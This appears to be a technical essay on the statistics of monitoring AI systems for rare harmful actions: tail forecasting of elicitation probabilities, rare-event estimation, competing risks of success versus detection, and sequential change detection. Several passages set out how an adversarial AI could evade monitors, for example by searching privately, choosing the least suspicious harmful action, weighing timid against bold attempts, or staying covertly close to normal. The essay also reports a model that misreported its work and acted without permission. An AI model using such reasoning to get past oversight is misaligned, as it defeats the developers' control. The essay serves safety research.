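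For example, suppose 5,000 of a million actions are harmful, and they score one standard deviation higher on average than honest ones. An alarm set at a score of 4.75 has a 65% chance of missing all 5,000. If every action were honest, about 22,750 would score above 2, give or take 150. With the harmful actions included, about 23,430 do. An excess that large would occur by chance about once in 400,000 times.

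The count would not identify which actions are harmful. Because the excess is only 3%, the company would also need to know the honest distribution very accurately, and a new project or a change in coding style could easily produce a difference of that size. Counting also loses its advantage when harmful actions are very rare. Donoho and Jin show that for large n, once harmful actions number fewer than about the fourth root of n (32 in a million), no method does better than looking at the highest scores. If the harmful actions are too few and too weak, every method fails. Cai and Wu (2012) derived similar limits for non-Gaussian distributions in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*.

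### Attempts that resemble one another

The theorem assumes independent draws, but an AI system that finds a promising idea will probably try it more than once. For many sequences in which nearby values are related, the largest of n values behaves like the largest of θn independent ones, where θ, called the extremal index, lies between 0 and 1. *Some variations on the extremal index* (Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) explains that 1/θ is the average size of a cluster of extreme values. In one of its examples, each value is the largest of three neighbouring random numbers, so one very large number produces three large values in a row, and θ is 1/3.

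If breaches come in clusters of three, a million attempts with a one-in-a-million chance each have a 28% chance of at least one breach, instead of 63%. *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications* (2020) notes that, in the long run, this kind of dependence never makes the maximum larger than it would be with independent attempts. But it doesn't make a weak protocol safe. With clusters of three (θ = 1/3), the attacker needs three times as many attempts for the same overall risk, and a breach is still certain eventually if the threshold is fixed and the tail is unbounded. Similarity between actions also helps a hidden wrongdoer, as it does when the monitor may be blind.

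How much extremes cluster also depends on the noise's tail. Suppose each value in a process is 90% of the previous one plus fresh noise. If the noise is Gaussian, θ is 1, so extremes do not cluster in the limit. If it is heavy-tailed with exponent 2, θ is 0.19, and extremes come in groups of about five. A company that noticed the start of such a group could prevent the rest by stopping the system at once.

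Majumdar and colleagues reach the same conclusion for weak correlation by dividing the sequence into nearly independent blocks. This method fails when the correlation extends over the whole sequence, and they write that no general theory exists for that case. A single flaw shared by every attempt, as in the earlier monitor example, produces this kind of correlation.

### An adversary that searches

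A more serious objection is that a capable adversary doesn't choose its attempts at random. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism from 28 pathogens. Experts estimated the chance that terrorists would choose each target, pathogen and so on, as they would estimate the chance of an earthquake, and the model multiplied these small numbers together. Parnell, Borio and colleagues, who had served on a committee that reviewed the work, argued in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) that the same method would have rated the attacks of 11 September 2001 as insignificant. They wrote that terrorists select the best option they can find rather than assign probabilities to their choices. They recommended models that work out the attacker's best response to a given set of defences.

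How much an adversary learns from a failed attempt can matter more than the number of attempts. Someone who guesses a combination lock's six-digit code at random needs about 693,000 guesses for an even chance of opening it. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, 60 guesses are always enough, because the guesser learns from each failure. The best attempt then improves much faster than it would with random guesses.

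An adversary can also do much of its searching in private. An AI system might consider a million possible changes and submit only the one it judges strongest. The company sees one attempt, but if the system judges well, that attempt is as strong as the best of a million, so n has to count the candidates considered and not just the attempts made. Suppose strengths are Gaussian and a random attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold. If the system judges perfectly, the attempt it submits has a 63% chance of success. If its judgements have a correlation of only 0.5 with the true strengths, the chance is about 0.4%. This drop is a reason to keep the details of a monitor secret, although 0.4% is still about 4,000 times a random attempt's chance of success.

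A wrongdoer can use the same search to lower its suspicion scores. If it can predict them, it will choose the least suspicious way to do each harmful thing, and its highest score will rise much more slowly with more attempts than it would if the scores were random draws.

A bounded tail protects against a system that searches for stronger attempts only if the system is incapable of exceeding the bound. If the bound is just the strongest attempt a company has seen in its tests, the system may find a stronger one by searching.

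## Forecasting rare AI failures from small tests

Most failed attempts reveal little about how close they came to success, but language models are easier to study. A model computes a probability for every possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same query can get a thousand refusals and then a harmful answer. Developers can use these probabilities to measure the chance of a harmful answer even for a query that has never produced one.

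A query's elicitation probability is the probability that it makes a model produce a specified unwanted behaviour. If every instance of that behaviour led to a breach, the p of the earlier sections would equal the average elicitation probability of all the queries the model receives.

Testing only one answer per query misses most of this risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports tests of five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the testers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, also complied with 1.6% in the one-answer test, but its figure with 10,000 answers was 64%. The one-answer test did not show this difference between the models.

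### Extending the line

In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for forecasting the riskiest queries in a large deployment from a much smaller test. It starts by measuring the elicitation probability p of each test query and converting it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A p of one in a million has a score of −2.6, a p of 1% has a score of −1.5, and a p of 50% has a score of 0.37. However high the score, p stays below 1, so extending a line on this scale can never give an impossible probability.

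The next step is to rank the scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score marks roughly the level that one query in 1,000 exceeds, the second highest the level that two in 1,000 exceed, and so on. Let S be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln S = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, set S to 1/n and solve for ψ:

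ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting this score back gives the forecast probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The size of the exponent halves, from 8 to 4, when the queries are ten times rarer. If the trend is a straight line on the ψ scale, the exponent halves again with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

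| One query in | Elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% |

The last three rows are forecasts. The test itself would probably have contained nothing alarming.

A straight line on this scale means an exponential tail, which belongs to the Gumbel family, one of the three that extreme value theory allows. Anthropic expects this family by analogy with training, where a model's average error falls along a smooth power law, because searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy makes the line plausible, but only experiments can show whether real tails follow it.

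### Three measures of risk

Anthropic forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries in a deployment.
- Behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each of them once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_n), where p₁ to p_n are the queries' elicitation probabilities.

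Aggregate risk is closest to the chance of at least one breach, and it can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. In the example above, the aggregate risk in a deployment of 100,000 queries averages about 43%, even though the worst-query risk is about 10% and only one query in 5.4 million has an elicitation probability above 50%. A test that drew one answer to each of 1,000 queries would have about a 0.6% chance of eliciting the behaviour.

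### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries seeking information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers divided these into small test sets and much larger simulated deployments, and used each test set to forecast behaviour in its deployment. The worst-query experiments used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, and four versions of Claude. In most cases, the researchers chose one specific sentence as the unwanted behaviour, because they could compute its probability without generating any answers.

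The log-normal baseline, included for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the test scores and extrapolates from it, so it relies mostly on ordinary queries instead of the most extreme ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
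| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line did better on all three, which supports the idea that the middle of a distribution is a poor guide to its tail. It also improved more with larger tests. Going from 100 to 1,000 test queries reduced its average worst-query error by 0.68, compared with 0.08 for the baseline.

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of these large errors probably did not matter, because some of the true risks were as low as 10^−40, and a forecast of 10^−35 would have been just as reassuring. The paper's introduction gives a higher success rate, 86%, but only for misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000.

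The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, while the baseline underestimated it in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

In one of two smaller experiments that came closer to real use, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of the dangerous information. The worst-query forecasts, for deployments of up to 10,000 queries, were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but at least one deployment query did, the forecast correctly predicted this three quarters of the time.

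The other experiment used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere. The researchers varied the standing instructions that set up the model as, for example, a sales or medical assistant, and forecast how likely the model was to choose the misaligned answer under the worst instructions. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, half the baseline's. But a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it would do as an agent.

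None of these deployments was more than about a thousand times larger than its test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line to a deployment a million times larger than the test. Anthropic describes this as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but a small error in the slope causes a larger forecast error the further the line is extended. If the exponent in the earlier example shrank to 0.6 times its previous value at each tenfold step, instead of 0.5 times, one query in 116 million would have an elicitation probability above 50%, rather than one in 5.4 million.

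### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of query

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the errors in such forecasts come from. For large tests, and leaving out a remainder that is small for many tails, their result for the highest score is

forecast − actual = noise + curvature − missing kinds

The noise comes from chance differences between sets of queries. It has the same distribution for every model, apart from a change of scale. With ten scores, it tends to make the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the level that one query in 1,001 exceeds, but on a logarithmic scale the highest score is on average exceeded less often than that, so the line climbs too steeply. This may be why Anthropic's forecasts were too high more often than too low.

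The curvature term arises when the true tail isn't a straight line. The forecast is too high if the tail is lighter than exponential and too low if it is heavier.

The third term is the most worrying for safety. It arises when a dangerous kind of query is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment, like the one-in-a-million attempts with a Pareto tail in the earlier example. The forecast can then be far too low, even if the line fits the ordinary queries well, because it describes only those queries.

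Real prompts seem to have this problem. Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts were too low for all eleven models on toxic prompts that people had sent to chatbots. They based each prompt's score on the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The models ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In one case, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050 prompts.

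Anthropic's better results are probably due in part to how it generated its queries. A single model wrote all the queries about a given substance from the same instruction, so they were likely more alike than messages from thousands of strangers would be.

### Changing the model instead of the forecaster

If a model's scores on common queries carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common queries can work. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its common failures predict its rare ones.

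The training method repeatedly splits a large collection of queries at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. It fits the line to each test set, measures how far the highest scores in the simulated deployment are from the line, and adjusts the model to reduce the gap.

A model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a trial without protection against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the unwanted behaviour rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks each adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a query's risk score.

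Researchers tested the method in two artificial settings. One was a password game, in which users try to make a language model reveal a secret password it has been told to protect. The most dangerous kind of prompt made up 0.32% of the total, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained some. Training with the method cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while training the model only to avoid leaking the password cut it by a factor of less than 6.

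In the other setting, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. Here the training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training to perform the task well, which cut it by a factor of 15. It did better than ordinary training only after a further correction to both forecasts, which raised the factors to 52 and 26 respectively. These factors are for squared errors, so a factor of 60 means the typical error became about eight times smaller, and a factor of 14 means about four times smaller.

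The gains on the real toxic prompts were smaller. The first attempts ruined the models' replies, but a version that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of new prompts.

The method needs a large collection of queries like those in the deployment, including the rare kinds, so it can't protect against a kind of failure if nobody has collected queries that cause it. Training against a risk score can also make the score misleading. The password score was based only on the first word of each reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in its answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model for leaks. Before training, the model leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where the password appeared only after the first word. After training, it leaked the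 password in none.

### Estimating rare outputs directly

Testers can extrapolate without ever observing a severe failure. In other methods, such as importance sampling, they find failures and then work out how rare they are. Suppose a failure occurs only on inputs that contain a particular word, and one input in 10,000 contains it. Testers who use only inputs with that word will find the failure 10,000 times as often, and can divide the rate they find by 10,000 to get the overall rate.

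Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared it with other methods on very small models. The inputs were random strings of several types, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code. The rare event was the model choosing one particular next word, with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The researchers knew the true probabilities because they had run the model on about four billion inputs of each type, but each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

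Importance sampling was the most accurate method, followed by methods that fit a distribution to the numbers inside the model and extrapolate into its tail. Ordinary random sampling was the least accurate. But importance sampling works only if its search finds some inputs that trigger the rare event. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that for the rarest events, the search often finds none and the method returns an estimate of zero, which is the worst possible error if the event would be a catastrophe.

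The new method splits a rare event into stages. For example, it might split a one-in-a-million event into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. At each stage, the method keeps the cases closest to the event and generates more like them. It usually scored best when errors in either direction were penalised about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more, an older method could score better because it tended to overestimate. A developer who wants to prevent an irreversible breach has good reason to prefer that bias.

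Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning applied rare-event methods to longer answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) separates estimating how often rare events happen from exploring what they look like. Its experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, so they demonstrate the technique but do not measure dangerous behavior.

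*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the other paper, does measure harmful answers. Its method creates an unsafe version of a model, samples answers from it, and gives less weight to answers the original model was less likely to produce. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. Anthropic had mostly used the probability of one fixed sentence because sampling took so much computation, and this method could give its forecasts a more realistic starting point.

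The paper also found that innocent rewording can greatly change a request's elicitation probability. For one request, the riskiest of 25 rewordings raised it from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. Forecasts of the worst case among 70% of the reworded requests, based on the other 30%, were accurate. But the split was random, so nearly every original request had versions in both groups, and the test shows little about kinds of request missing from the sample used for forecasting.

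Schwarzer and Niekum warn that causing many severe failures on purpose may be dangerous even during a test, which is one reason they prefer extrapolation.

### Estimating a failure without finding one

It is sometimes easy to estimate the probability of a rare event even when nobody can find an example of it. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any input into a scrambled string. Finding an input that produces a particular string is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that string is simple to calculate if the strings behave as if they were random.

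The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour by analysing the model's internal workings. If a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each was active 1% of the time, the estimate would be 0.01^20, or 10^−40, assuming the features were independent. If one cause could activate all of them, the true probability might be as high as 1%, so correlated failures are as great a problem here as they are for safeguards. The center acknowledged that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

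*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, more encouraging result for simple networks with random weights. Its method tracks how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. Using about as much computation as 5,700 random samples, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%. Random sampling with that much computation would almost always return zero. But these networks were untrained, and the method does not yet handle the structure that training creates, which is where a dangerous behaviour would be.

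### Whether test queries resemble real ones

All these estimates apply only to the queries used to produce them. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often twelve models give extremely long answers to artificial prompts drawn from a precisely defined distribution. The results changed substantially with the distribution, and the researchers present them as a way to compare models, not as rates to expect in real use.

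Anthropic's forecasts likewise assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even a tiny difference between the two can make a forecast arbitrarily wrong if the deployment is large enough.

OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* forecasts how often a new model will show unwanted behaviour after release. It takes real conversations, replaces the old model's reply with one from the new model, and counts how often the behaviour appears. After release, the company can compare the forecast with what happens. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a study of GPT-5.4. For kinds of behaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test built from difficult prompts.

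Counting failures this way can't measure very rare ones, as Eshra and colleagues point out. Extrapolation can estimate them, but it depends on realistic queries. Replayed conversations could supply the test set to extrapolate from. This would be harder for agents that use tools, since a faithful replay may have to recreate files, network services and anything else the agent can change. The coding agent in the earlier examples is therefore one of the hardest systems to forecast.

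The forecasts also assume that users don't adapt. In the earlier example, the aggregate risk of 43% applied to 100,000 different queries, each answered once. A user who found the worst query, which had a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer, could repeat it and would have a 90% chance of getting at least one harmful answer within 22 tries. A developer who expects such users should pay more attention to worst-query risk than to aggregate risk.

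### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested breaks the assumption in another way, even if the test queries match real ones in every respect the testers considered. Suppose a model would do harm in one real task in a hundred, but mistakes a test for real use only once in 10,000 times. Its measured rate of harm will be one in a million, which is 10,000 times too low.

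In Schwarzer and Niekum's terms, real use is then a kind of query missing from the test set. The forecast might still give some warning if some tests looked more realistic than others, because the most realistic tests would tend to have the highest scores and the line would extend the trend in those scores. There would be no such trend if all the tests shared a feature that marked them as tests.

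Replayed conversations should contain fewer signs of being a test than invented ones. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in simulated deployments as in real use, which was not true of traditional evaluations. This is good evidence that the simulation looks realistic to the models studied, though it is weaker evidence for a model that hides its suspicions.

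The Alignment Research Center hopes to detect a deceptive model by estimating its probability of catastrophic behaviour in testing. Even a model that is extremely good at recognising tests will probably mistake one for real use occasionally, so this probability should be tiny but still far higher than that of a harmless model, which would almost never cause a complicated catastrophe by accident. Even a rough estimate could tell the two apart. However, the method would have to work on a trained network and detect the probability of behaviour too rare for any search to find. It would also need an automatic way to recognise a catastrophe, which the center says it doesn't yet know how to build.

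Developers can also keep measuring after release. Anthropic suggests tracking the highest elicitation probability among the queries a deployed model receives, and using the trend line to forecast how much longer the deployment can safely continue. Because the scores would come from real use, the forecast could change as usage changed. But this method can only forecast dangers that build up gradually. If the first query of a new kind causes an irreversible breach, developers would score it too late to prevent the harm.

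## The race between success and detection

Even an accurate forecast of how often attempts succeed doesn't account for detection. A failed attempt may expose the system that made it, and if the developer then shuts that system down, it can make no more attempts. Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks, a term from medical research, where a patient who dies of one disease can no longer die of another.

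### Which comes first

Suppose each attempt has a probability s of success and a probability d of detection, and otherwise fails silently. Suppose also that both probabilities stay the same and that the first detection ends the attempts. For a breach to happen at attempt k, the k − 1 attempts before it must all have failed silently, which has probability (1 − s − d)^(k − 1). Multiplying by s and adding up over every possible k gives a geometric series:

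s × [1 + (1 − s − d) + (1 − s − d)² + …] = s/(s + d)

We can get the same answer without the series. A silent failure changes nothing, so only the attempt that ends the sequence matters. That attempt is either a success or a detection, with odds of s to d in favor of success.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (s) and a 10% chance of detection (d), the chance that success comes first is 0.1/10.1, or about 1%. Allowing the system more attempts can't raise the chance above that.

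| Attempts allowed | Chance of a breach with no detection | Chance of a breach with 10% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.99% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.99% |

The hazard never falls in this example, since every attempt that takes place has the same 0.1% chance of success. A breach is still not inevitable, because the attempts eventually stop, after about ten on average.

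If s equals d, the chance that success comes before detection is 50%, whether both are 10% or both are one in a billion. A safeguard that makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed therefore doesn't reduce the long-run chance of success if it also makes each attempt ten times less likely to be detected. AI control researchers use this reasoning to argue that a protocol doesn't have to stop every attempt if it is likely to expose the system early.

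An adversary that can choose between kinds of attempt should compare the ratio of s to d, not s alone. Repeated bold attempts, each with a 1% chance of success and a 50% chance of detection, end in a breach 2% of the time. Repeated timid attempts, each with a 0.01% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of detection, end in a breach 9% of the time, although each is a hundred times less likely to succeed. But it takes about 900 timid attempts on average to reach either outcome. If the company replaces the system after 100 attempts, timid attempts give the adversary less than a 1% chance of a breach, and bold attempts become the better choice.

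### When detection doesn't end the attempts

All this depends on the company stopping the system when it detects an attempt. Suppose only a fraction r of detections leads to a halt, and after the others the system carries on as before. The chance that success comes before a halt is then

s/(s + rd)

In the first example, where s is 0.1% and d is 10%, the chance of a breach rises from 1% to 9% if one detection in ten leads to a halt, and to 50% if one in a hundred does. If no detection does, a breach is certain in the long run, even though the company keeps detecting attempts.

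Repairing weaknesses can provide much of the protection that halting the system would. Suppose the company never stops the system, but after each detection it fixes enough weaknesses to halve s. The chance of a breach ever happening is then about 2%, because the risk between one detection and the next keeps halving. This estimate assumes the fixes cover whatever the system would try next. If the system learns from being detected and switches to a weakness the fixes missed, s could stay the same.

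A slow halt also adds risk. If copies of the system make ten more attempts before the order to stop takes effect, the 1% risk doubles. If they make a thousand more, the chance of a breach during that time is 63%.

Nobody has published a figure for r, but OpenAI's record in 2026 gives some idea of what developers do after an alarming finding. In July, OpenAI described unwanted behaviour by an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company paused access, built new tests based on the behaviour it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under continued monitoring.

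In August, OpenAI faced both a security incident involving its models and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one form of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. The slowdown was short, and the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

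On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a report for the *Wall Street Journal*, attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Zeff called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Some early coverage, such as Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, described a delay rather than a cancellation.

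These cases are encouraging but limited evidence about r. OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra's faults in tests, before any customer depended on the model, when stopping cost less than it would have later. A company is also more likely to announce the alarms it acted on than the ones it ignored, so the published cases probably make r look higher than it is. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. The objection matters for the arithmetic because r depends on the decisions of a company that loses money by halting.

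Even a complete halt applies only to one model. OpenAI told Zeff's newspaper that it would concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). If each new model tried to cause harm and had a 1% chance of a breach before the company stopped it, the chance of at least one breach would be 9.5% over ten models and 50% over seventy. Repetition would then favour the attackers again, because the risk would accumulate over successive models as it does over repeated attempts.

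Some halts are much narrower than that. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers who build on its models, describes a stop that ends one conversation. The stop can come after the agent has completed the action that caused concern, and it doesn't undo earlier actions. If another copy of the same model can make the same attempt in the next conversation, ending the first one hardly changes the chance of a breach.

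OpenAI's August rules give staff who receive a highest-priority alert 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a good rule for raising r, since indecision leads to a halt. By November some halts were automatic. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a system that stops training work if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, and another that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

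### The monitor that sees nothing

The chance of detection may also be zero without anyone knowing it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the monitor is blind to everything this adversary does, as in the earlier example of a clean record. A blind monitor never ends the attempts, so in the long run a breach is certain. With s at 0.1%, d at 10% for a working monitor, and a halt after every detection, the total chance of a breach is

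0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 6%

Blindness accounts for five sixths of this total. If the company improves the monitor so that it catches half of all attempts when it isn't blind, the total falls only to 5.2%. Halving the chance of blindness instead reduces the total to 3.5%.

Limiting the number of attempts helps in this case, though it made almost no difference with a working monitor. The total is about 4% if the system can make at most 1,000 attempts, and 1.4% if it can make at most 100. So a company that regularly retires or retrains its agents gets some protection from a kind of failure it can't detect.

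The 5% is an assumption, and a developer would find it hard to replace with a measurement. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, March 2026) reported that OpenAI's internal monitor examined tens of millions of coding-agent runs over five months and never raised an alert at the highest level. A monitor unable to detect misbehaviour would also have raised none. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI acknowledges it can't yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in real use, and that doing so would take more targeted tests.

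### How evidence accumulates

So far we have treated detection as a single moment when somebody recognises an attempt. Repetition also helps detection because many small oddities that prove nothing separately can be conclusive together.

Suppose an honest coding agent opens a file unrelated to its task in 1% of tasks, while a dishonest agent looking for weaknesses does so in 3%. Opening such a file is three times as likely if the agent is dishonest, and not opening one is about 1.02 times as likely if it is honest. Multiplying by 3 for each task in which the agent opens such a file, and dividing by 1.02 for each task in which it doesn't, gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better dishonesty explains the whole record than honesty does.

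The statistician Abraham Wald turned this into a test in 1945. The watcher updates the ratio after every observation and stops when it rises above an upper limit, which counts as proof of misconduct, or falls below a lower one, which counts as proof of honesty. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) traces the statistical study of such monitoring to Wald's work.

If the upper limit is 1,000, an honest agent has at most a 0.1% chance of ever reaching it, however long the test runs. This is because every possible record that ends when the ratio first reaches 1,000 is at least 1,000 times as probable for a dishonest agent as for an honest one. The probabilities of these records add up to at most 1 for a dishonest agent, so they add up to at most 1/1,000 for an honest one. The watcher can therefore check as often as it likes without the risk of a false accusation rising above 0.1%.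 With an alarm that judges each action separately, that risk keeps growing as the agent takes more actions.

A dishonest agent's ratio grows exponentially on average, so it is easier to follow the logarithm, which grows by a steady amount per task. If f₁(x) is the probability of an observation x from a dishonest agent and f₀(x) its probability from an honest one, the average growth is

D = Σ f₁(x) × ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x))

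This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution differs from another. In the example it is 0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99), or about 0.013 per task. The ratio reaches 1,000 when its logarithm reaches 6.9, after about 525 tasks.

| Share of tasks in which the dishonest agent opens an unrelated file | Evidence per task, D | Tasks needed to reach a ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
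| 10% | 0.14 | 48 |
| 3% | 0.013 | 525 |
| 1.1% | 0.00005 | 141,000 |

When the difference from honest behaviour is small, halving it makes the test about four times as long. A company can shorten the test by pooling evidence from many copies of a model. If a thousand copies all behave in the same slightly unusual way, the company needs only 141 tasks from each to detect even the difference in the last row. But if only one copy misbehaves, pooling makes it harder to detect, because the honest copies dilute the evidence.

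### When an honest agent changes

Wald's test assumes that the agent was dishonest from the start, but an agent might behave well for a year and then change after an update or when it receives new permissions. In the 3% example, the logarithm of the ratio falls by an average of 0.009 for each honest task, so after 10,000 of them it stands at about −92. If the agent then became dishonest, it would take about 7,000 more tasks for the logarithm to return to zero, so the agent's good record would delay its detection.

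In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page solved this with a running total. Each observation adds the logarithm of its ratio to the total, which resets to zero whenever it would become negative. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that the expected contribution of each observation is negative before the change and positive after it. The total therefore stays close to zero while the agent is honest and starts to climb soon after the agent stops being honest. The watcher raises an alarm when the total passes a chosen threshold.

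Because the total keeps starting again, an honest agent will eventually set off a false alarm, just as a constant hazard eventually produces a breach. What the watcher can choose is the average time between false alarms, which statisticians write as γ. In 1971 Gary Lorden showed that when γ is large, no method can have a worst-case average delay in detecting the change much below

ln γ / D

and Page's method reaches this limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the intuition: each observation after the change supplies D units of evidence on average, and a watcher who wants a false alarm only once in γ observations has to collect ln γ units before raising one. The paper applies the formula to the point at which a language model starts to make things up. It estimates 3.5 units of evidence for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a detector that allows one false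 alarm per 100 tokens would need at least 1.3 tokens on average.

The delay before detection grows only logarithmically as false alarms become rarer, which greatly helps the watcher. In the 3% example, one false alarm per million tasks goes with a delay of about 1,050 tasks, and one per billion with about 1,570. The company can thus make false alarms a thousand times rarer with about 50% more delay.

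### Staying close to normal

Lorden's formula takes the dishonest behaviour as given, but an adversary who knows about the monitor can choose how to behave. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, studied an adversary who knows how many false alarms the watcher will tolerate and keeps its behaviour correspondingly close to normal. They call the adversary covert if the detection delay grows in proportion to γ instead of ln γ. The alarm is then hardly more useful than a false one, because it comes at about the time an honest agent would have set one off.

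To stay covert, the adversary has to keep D below about 1/γ. If scores follow a bell curve and misconduct raises the average score by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2, so δ can be at most roughly 1/√γ. With one false alarm per million actions, this limit is about a thousandth of a standard deviation.

Behaviour so close to normal may not achieve much. Ramtin and colleagues measure total damage as the delay multiplied by the damage per action, and they assume that damage per action increases with the divergence from normal. Suppose damage per action is proportional to δ, and γ is one million. An adversary that shifts its scores by a full standard deviation lasts about 28 actions and does 28 units of damage. One that shifts them by a thousandth of a standard deviation lasts about 560,000 actions and does 560 units. If damage per action is proportional to δ² instead, the first adversary does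 far more damage than the second.

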